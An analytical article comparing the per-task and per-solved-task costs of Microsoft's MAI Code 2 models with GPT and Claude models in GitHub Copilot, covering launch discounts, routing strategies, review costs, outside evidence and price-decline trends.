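Small models have become much cheaper since June, when MAI-Code-1-Flash cost 25% less than Haiku 4.5 for input and 10% less for output. In September OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at most at half its predecessor's rates, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*. Haiku 5.5 now starts at the same price as Luna. Both cost half as much as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for input and less than half as much for output.

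### Microsoft's cost per task

*MAI Code 2* (Fadda, 2026) lists Microsoft's estimates of the average cost of one attempt at a benchmark task. The last column doubles the cost of Microsoft's two models and leaves the others unchanged.

| Model | Cost per task at launch | Cost per task at list price |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.309 | $0.618 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | $0.761 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | $6.306 |
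| MAI Code 2 Flash | $0.052 | $0.104, if its price also doubles |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.080 | $0.080 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.319 | $0.319 |

The launch figures match three of Microsoft's four advertised comparisons. MAI Code 2 costs 41% as much as Sol and 5% as much as Opus 5.5, and Flash costs 65% as much as Luna. Flash costs 16% as much as Haiku 5.5 by the same figures, but Microsoft AI advertises 20%. The advertised number makes Flash look more expensive, so rounding up is a likely explanation.

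Uber caps each employee's spending on each tool at $1,500 a month, which would cover about 240 attempts by Opus 5.5, 1,970 by Sol or 4,850 by MAI Code 2 at the launch price.

### Why Opus 5.5 costs so much more

Opus 5.5 cost 8.3 times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol. Every Opus rate is exactly twice Sol's for requests of up to 272,000 input tokens, so token prices account for only a factor of two. At Sol's prices, Opus's tokens would still have cost $3.15 per task, or 4.1 times what Sol cost. GitHub charges more for Sol's longer requests, so if Sol made many of those, the difference in token use was even greater.

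Microsoft ran all the models at maximum reasoning effort, which probably accounts for part of the 4.1. Each company sets its own maximum, and Anthropic may let Opus reason and check its work for much longer than OpenAI lets Sol.

If Opus added 5,000 tokens to the conversation at each step and wrote half of them, a thirty-step run would cost about $2.69 with caching, and a sixty-step run about $6.27. An effort setting that doubles the number of steps would therefore more than double the cost.

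Opus may also use more tokens than Sol at any setting, or it may be less efficient in Copilot's harness than in Anthropic's own. Anthropic claims that typical work costs about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, through lower prices and fewer tokens, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). But this compares Opus 5.5 with an older Claude model, so it could still use far more tokens than Sol.

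Running the same tasks at several effort levels would separate these causes. Without such a test, "5% of the price" applies only to maximum effort. At a moderate setting, a developer might pay much less than $6.31 for Opus, and MAI Code 2's price advantage would shrink unless its own cost fell by the same proportion.

Microsoft's cost figure for Sol looks reasonable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the cost at $0.72 per task at maximum effort. Its tests differ from Microsoft's and cover more than coding, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in Microsoft's figure less likely.

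At launch, MAI Code 2's input and output rates are a quarter of Sol's, but its cost per task is 41% of Sol's. It may have used more tokens than Sol. Its discount on cached text may also be smaller, since Sol's is 95% and Microsoft's earlier coding models had only 90%. If MAI Code 2 also gets 90%, its cached text costs half as much as Sol's instead of a quarter, which would raise the cost per task because agents reread a lot of cached text.

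Request length matters even more for the small models. Haiku 5.5 cost four times as much per task as Luna, although their prices are identical for requests of up to 100,000 input tokens. Above that, all of Haiku's rates are five times as high, while Luna's stay the same up to 272,000. Long agent runs at maximum effort can easily pass 100,000 tokens, so the surcharge could explain most of the difference even if both models used the same number of tokens. On a short job such as the renewal-date bug, Haiku might cost about the same as Luna, and Flash's saving over Haiku would then be much smaller than 80%.

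### After 17 May 2027

When the launch discount ends, MAI Code 2's cost per task rises from 41% to 81% of Sol's, and from 5% to 10% of Opus's. The saving over Sol falls from 45 cents per attempt to 14 cents. Microsoft AI advertises "production quality at less than half the price", which is true relative to Sol only during the discount.

吴 reports that Flash's $0.052 per task also includes a 50% launch discount. If its price doubles too when the discount ends, Flash will cost about 30% more per task than Luna instead of less, but still only a third as much as Haiku.

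A company budgeting for steady use throughout 2027 can expect to pay an average of about $0.50 per attempt, or 66% of Sol's cost, because the launch price would apply for 137 days and the list price for the other 228.

Many customers may never pay the list price, because Microsoft replaces its coding models quickly. It released MAI Code 2 Flash 98 days after MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. At that pace, a successor to MAI Code 2 would arrive well before May. Microsoft could charge more for the successor, so a team that switches to MAI Code 2 for the discount risks facing a higher price when the next model arrives.

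Rivals' prices will probably change too. OpenAI halved its token prices and then raised the discount on cached text between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that the newer model cost 64% less per task. Another drop half that size would make Sol cheaper than MAI Code 2 at list price. Google has also used temporary pricing in Copilot. Its Gemini 4 Carbon was half price there until 1 December 2026 and now costs the same per token as Opus 5.5.

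### Cost per solved task

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed takes failures into account:

cost per solved task = cost per task / pass rate

For MAI Code 2 at launch, that is $0.309 / 0.632, or about $0.49. The other models' figures, using Microsoft's average scores, are:

| Model | Average score | Cost per solved task at launch | At list price |
|---|---|---|---|
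| MAI Code 2 | 63.2% | $0.49 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $1.19 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $9.66 | $9.66 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | 61.0% | $0.09 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.1% | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.9% | $0.59 | $0.59 |

The figures for the larger models are approximate because FrontierCode gives partial credit. They aren't directly comparable with the figures for the small models, whose averages leave out FrontierCode.

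Dividing the cost per attempt by the score hardly changes the ratios among the three larger models, because their scores are close. It helps Flash more, which at list price would cost 30% more than Luna per attempt but only 17% more per solved task, because it succeeds more often.

On these averages, Sol is a more serious competitor to MAI Code 2 than Opus is. Sol scored only 1.2 points below Opus, at about an eighth of the cost. A price-conscious customer who is happy with either model's quality would already have chosen Sol, and would save 18% per solved task by moving to MAI Code 2 at list price. The 95% saving applies to customers who use Opus at maximum effort, and some of them probably have a reason to, such as Opus's much better score on SWE-Atlas.

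### Letting the cheap model try first

A company can also combine the models by giving every task to MAI Code 2 and passing its failures to Opus 5.5. For 100 tasks like those in Microsoft's benchmarks, treating the average score as a pass rate:

1. MAI Code 2 attempts all 100, which costs $30.90 at the launch price.
2. A check finds that about 63 of the results are correct and 37 are wrong.
3. Opus attempts the 37 failures, which costs about $232.
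4. The total is about $263, compared with $631 for giving all 100 tasks to Opus.

That saves 58%. At list price the total rises to $294 and the saving falls to 53%, so the end of the discount makes little difference here. Opus accounts for most of the bill in both cases.

The combination should also solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, since Opus attempts every task MAI Code 2 fails. However, Opus won't solve 65% of the 37 remaining tasks, because they are likely to be harder than average.

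This arrangement works only if step 2 catches the wrong fixes. The benchmarks have hidden tests or graders to find wrong answers, but a company usually has only the tests it has already written. If its check misses a fifth of MAI Code 2's failures, about seven wrong fixes go into the product. The bill also falls by $46 because Opus never gets those tasks, so the bad check makes the arrangement look cheaper. Without the leap-year test in the renewal-date example, the company would have recorded the first, wrong fix as a success costing 31 cents.

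A check can also reject correct fixes. If it rejects a tenth of them, six more tasks go to Opus, at a cost of about $40.

Checking the cheap model's work properly may cost more than running the model. GitHub estimates that Copilot's automated code review averages $0.25 at the lightest setting, $1.50 at the middle and $10 at the highest, before charges for the machines that run it. A middle-level review of all 100 first attempts would add $150 to the $263 and use up about 40% of the saving. Reviewing them all at the highest level would cost more than giving every task to Opus. Running a project's existing tests is much cheaper, so this arrangement works best for code that already has good tests.

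It is also better for Opus to start afresh than to take over a long conversation. Copilot charges $5 per million tokens to store text in Opus's cache for the first time, so handing over a 100,000-token conversation costs 50 cents before Opus does any work. That is more than MAI Code 2's average attempt costs. The old conversation may also be full of the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

### "Good enough" models and the cost of failure

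Microsoft argues that most programming doesn't need the strongest model. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* says that a model tuned for one product can match or beat frontier models in that product while its tokens cost far less in total. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, describes this as a bet that software teams need affordable, specialised models more than frontier performance on every job.

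The cheap model is a sensible choice for a lot of work. Adding a missing default to a switch statement doesn't require a $6 attempt, because a checking tool can confirm the repair immediately and another try with the cheap model costs pennies. The same is true of explaining a short function to a developer who can tell whether the explanation makes sense.

Companies can avoid many wasted first attempts by routing, or choosing a model for each task before work starts. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks go to MAI Code 2 and the 20 hardest go to Opus. At the average costs above, the bill is $151 at launch and $176 at list price, well below the $263 for trying MAI Code 2 first on every task. The real saving would be smaller because the hard tasks would cost more than average.

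But the router has to recognise the hard tasks, and some of them, like the complaint about billing dates, look routine at first. Copilot's automatic setting already chooses models for users, and Microsoft released a separate model for routing and classification, Decision 1.1, at Ignite. Microsoft also wants to pay Anthropic less, which gives it a reason to send work to its own models. Customers who use automatic routing should check how often the chosen model's work needs fixing.

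The main argument against relying on cheap attempts is that a bad run can waste a lot of a developer's time. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) gives this as a reason to consider Opus for ambiguous debugging, changes across a repository and long autonomous jobs. The comparison uses Sol's previous version, which it recommends for routine edits and high-volume work.

That time is easy to add to the calculation:

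cost per solved task = (cost of tokens + cost of human review) / pass rate

If a developer costs $100 an hour and spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, each review costs about $16.67. On Microsoft's average scores, a solved task then costs about $27 with MAI Code 2 and $35 with Opus. MAI Code 2 is still cheaper, but by 24% rather than the 95% without review costs. Because the scores are so close, each review would have to take nearly two hours before Opus became cheaper.

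The answer changes when the scores are further apart. On SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 scored 43.1% and Opus 57.5%. If the average token costs also apply there, a solved task with a ten-minute review costs about $39 with MAI Code 2 and $40 with Opus. Opus is cheaper if the review takes longer than about eleven minutes. Eleven minutes is a short time to check a reorganised billing system, and these figures leave out the cost of any mistake the reviewer misses.

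Human review also weakens the case for trying the cheap model first. If a developer does the checking in the earlier example, the 37 tasks that go to Opus each need a second review. The $368 saved on tokens covers those reviews only if each costs less than about $10, or six minutes of the developer's time. The arrangement may still be worthwhile if reviews cost slightly more, because it should solve some tasks that Opus alone would not.

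## Outside evidence and rival releases since 17 November 2026

In the days after the launch, every published score for MAI Code 2 came from Microsoft. On 18 November, 송 (2026) noted in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* that independent verification was still to come. On 19 November, Aleinikov found that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of leading models, did not list MAI Code 2, though it may have added the model since. TrustList also found no independent test of MAI Code 2.

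A missing score doesn't mean much after only two days. Aleinikov's review doesn't supply one, because its figures come from Microsoft's announcements, public price lists and developers' discussions.

### What an outside test could settle

MAI Code 2 launched only in Copilot, which makes it awkward to test. Organisations that run benchmarks usually connect each model to their own harness through an API, but Copilot provides the model and harness together. Outsiders can still run a benchmark through Copilot's command-line tool, as Microsoft did.

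One run of MAI Code 2 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 would cost about $27.50 at Microsoft's average cost per task, and five runs would cost about $138. Five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $2,800. The tasks would be the same ones Microsoft used, so the choice of tasks couldn't explain a different result. If MAI Code 2 averaged well below Microsoft's 84.6% over five runs, the likely reasons would be a different version of Copilot or different settings.

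A test in a neutral harness would be more useful, and SWE-Atlas would be a good benchmark to run in one. MAI Code 2 trailed Opus 5.5 by 14.4 points on SWE-Atlas, and a similar gap in a neutral harness would suggest that the weakness is in the model rather than in how Copilot searches code.

Flash is a little easier to test this way because developers with access to its limited Foundry preview can use it in their own software. For MAI Code 2, testers need Microsoft to release it on an outside platform. Microsoft has promised to release both models on OpenRouter and four other such platforms, but it is unclear whether any of the five carries them yet.

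### What developers have written

According to Aleinikov, the launch drew more than 500 points and 330 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Aleinikov describes the engineers there as cautious until Artificial Analysis has tested the model. Points are votes for a submission, so they measure interest in the news, not the quality of the model. Much of the discussion took place within hours of the announcement, before anyone could have used MAI Code 2 for long.

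GitHub invites users to post their experiences in a thread on its community forum. Users with a problem have more reason to post than those without one, so a count of happy and unhappy posts would be a poor measure of how often the model works. The thread is a good place to find specific faults that others can reproduce.

Records of what all users do with the code would be better evidence than posts, because they would include people who never post. Microsoft published such data for MAI-Code-1-Flash 57 days after its release. With the same delay, the first figures for MAI Code 2 would appear in mid-January 2027, though they would still come from Microsoft.

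### Two customers with custom models

Two customers quoted on Microsoft AI's product page, a 5G network operator and a developer of automated-driving software, report the most favourable results from outside Microsoft. Microsoft chose both quotations, and both customers got their main results with versions of Flash customised for their own work.

The operator says its custom Flash outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol at standard network analysis and is 50 times cheaper. In Microsoft's coding tests, the standard Flash model was only about 15 times cheaper than Sol per task. The larger gap is plausible, because a customised model has already learned what a good analysis looks like and may need shorter instructions and fewer steps. Sol may also have run at a high effort setting.

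The 50-fold saving may leave out the cost of the customisation. If an analysis costs 76 cents with Sol and 1.5 cents with the custom model, and the customisation cost $100,000, the operator would break even after about 134,000 analyses. That would take a little over two months at 2,000 analyses a day. At 50 a day it would take more than seven years, and the operator would have replaced the model by then.

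The operator doesn't say how it measured performance. It also says the larger MAI Code 2 offers "frontier performance" at a much lower price, but again gives no figures.

The driving-software company fine-tuned Flash on its past MISRA fixes. The tuned model produced ready-to-merge fixes in 44% of cases, at less than a tenth of the cost. That isn't an overall success rate, because it covers only cases where fixes from the company's usual frontier models had needed human rework. If such cases were 10% of the total, Flash's overall rate could range from 4.4% if it failed on all the others to 94.4% if it fixed them all.

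Even for the difficult cases, 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how the frontier models would do on a second attempt. Results vary between attempts, so some of those failures were probably due to chance. If a second attempt by the same frontier model would have fixed 35% of the cases, the tuned Flash model is mainly a cheaper way to try again, whereas a figure of 5% would mean that Flash learned something the frontier models lack.

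Flash may also have seen some of the test answers during training. The engineers who reworked the failed fixes presumably saved their corrections, and those corrections may be part of the fix history the company trained Flash on. The usual safeguard is to train on fixes made before a certain date and test on later ones, but the company doesn't say whether it did this.

The saving in engineers' time may also be less than 44%. If 100 fixes each need 30 minutes of rework, the total is 50 hours. With Flash, someone spends ten minutes checking each of its 100 attempts, which takes almost 17 hours, and then 28 hours reworking the remaining 56. That saves about five hours. The saving is much larger if a checking tool can reject most of the bad fixes automatically, and MISRA work is well suited to such tools.

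Developers who choose Flash in Copilot get the standard model, without either company's fine-tuning. Neither company reports how the standard model did on the same work, so readers can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. A version trained on repairs to car software might have become worse at building web pages, and the driving-software company would have little reason to notice. The two results are better evidence for fine-tuning a small model on a narrow, repetitive job than for using Flash as a general coding assistant.

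### GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2

Microsoft's comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol was out of date almost immediately, because GitHub added GPT-6.2 Sol and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra to Copilot on launch day. In GitHub's early code review tests, GPT-6.2 Sol found almost twice as many genuine problems as GPT-6.1 Sol, and its findings stayed accurate. The accuracy matters because a model can easily catch more bugs by raising more false alarms.

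GitHub doesn't give the number of issues. If GPT-6.1 Sol caught 20 out of 100, the new model still misses about 60. If it caught 45, the new model misses very few. Reviewing code also differs from writing it, so the result can't be converted into a score on Microsoft's four benchmarks. But even a modest improvement on those benchmarks would affect the comparison. If GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 70%, MAI Code 2 would have 90% of its performance instead of 98%.

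An indirect comparison is possible. Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Cognition has published coding scores for GPT-6 Astra, which can stand in for the new Sol:

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 (Microsoft) | GPT-6 Astra (Cognition) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | at least 88.3% |
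| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 53.3% |

On these figures, GPT-6.2 Sol would be slightly ahead of MAI Code 2 on all three, but the gaps are too small to mean much, especially as the two companies used different harnesses. Artificial Analysis also tests much more than coding, so the new Sol may be better or worse at programming than GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft faces a bigger risk on harder tasks such as those in FrontierCode 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra held up better than most models and MAI Code 2 has no published score.

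Claude Fable 5.2, which joined Copilot eight days before MAI Code 2, competes with it mainly for the hardest work. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Cognition's results, about 7 points above Microsoft's figure for MAI Code 2.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Epoch gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5 have nearly tied averages, but they could also differ that much on real work, in either direction.

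None of these results gives a cost for the tasks that Microsoft used. GitHub bills both GPT-6.2 models at OpenAI's list prices and limits them to Copilot's Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. MAI Code 2 is also on the cheaper Pro plan, where it doesn't compete with GPT-6.2.

GPT-6.2 Sol could also make MAI Code 2 more useful by checking the code it writes, since handing work to a cheap model first is only safe if something catches its mistakes. Based on Microsoft's average score, MAI Code 2 gets about 37 tasks in 100 wrong. A reviewer that catches 40% of those mistakes would miss 22, while one that catches 75% would miss 9. A company could use the two models this way as long as the reviews don't cost more than the cheap model saves.

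### How long a price lead lasts

Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves roughly every 99 days. If a rival costs *k* times as much as Microsoft's model and Microsoft's price stays the same, the rival catches up after:

time in months = 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(13)

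GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 2.5 times as much per task as MAI Code 2 at launch, a ratio that gives a little over four months. The table applies the same calculation to all four of Microsoft's comparisons. It shows what a model as good as each rival would cost when Microsoft's launch discount ends, assuming Flash's price doubles along with MAI Code 2's.

| Rival | Rival's cost per task at launch | Time to match Microsoft's launch cost | Rival's cost on 17 May 2027 | Microsoft's cost after the discount |
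|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 | 4 months | $0.21 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 | 14 months | $1.77 | $0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.08 | 2 months | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.32 | 8 to 9 months | $0.09 | $0.10 |

If the trend holds for coding, MAI Code 2 will lose its lead over Sol in late March 2027, before the discount ends. By the time it ends, a model as good as Sol would cost about a third as much as MAI Code 2. Only the lead over Opus 5.5 is large enough to last well beyond May.

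This is a rough guide and not a forecast. Prices fall in steps when companies release new models, so a lead can last for months and then end in a day. The trend also tracks the lowest price for a given score from any company, so a particular company may cut its prices more slowly or not at all. The rate varies a lot between tests. In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

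Microsoft can cut its prices too. Aleinikov reports that Maia 200, the company's own chip for running models, produces about 1.7 times as many tokens per watt. Even if electricity were the only cost of running a model, that gain would offset only two and a half months of the trend. To keep its lead, Microsoft would have to go on releasing cheaper models as often as it did in 2026.

A four-month lead is still useful to a Copilot customer, who can switch models from a menu and switch back later. It is worth less to a company that has to retest its whole workflow or pay for fine-tuning before it can switch, because the price advantage may disappear before the savings cover those costs.

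### Interruptions in November

Both models had problems in Copilot within nine days of the launch. On 18 November, GitHub reported reduced availability for Flash in *Degraded Availability for MAI Code 2 Flash in Copilot* (2026) and advised users to choose another model or Copilot Fusion. GitHub posted *MAI Code 2 Degredation* (2026) at 11:58 UTC on 25 November and marked the problem as resolved at 12:03. The interruption may have lasted longer than five minutes, since users can run into a fault before GitHub posts a notice.

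GitHub blamed an "upstream model provider" both times. For these models the provider is presumably another part of Microsoft, so Copilot can have this kind of failure even with in-house models. On 25 November GitHub promised a detailed root cause analysis, but it gave no more specific explanation in its notice.

A five-minute interruption hardly matters when someone is asking about a function, but it matters more when an agent is halfway through a long job. If the developer switches to GPT-6.1 Sol, the new model has to reread the conversation. For 100,000 tokens, that costs about 20 cents, or two-thirds of the price of an average MAI Code 2 attempt, so waiting a few minutes may be better.
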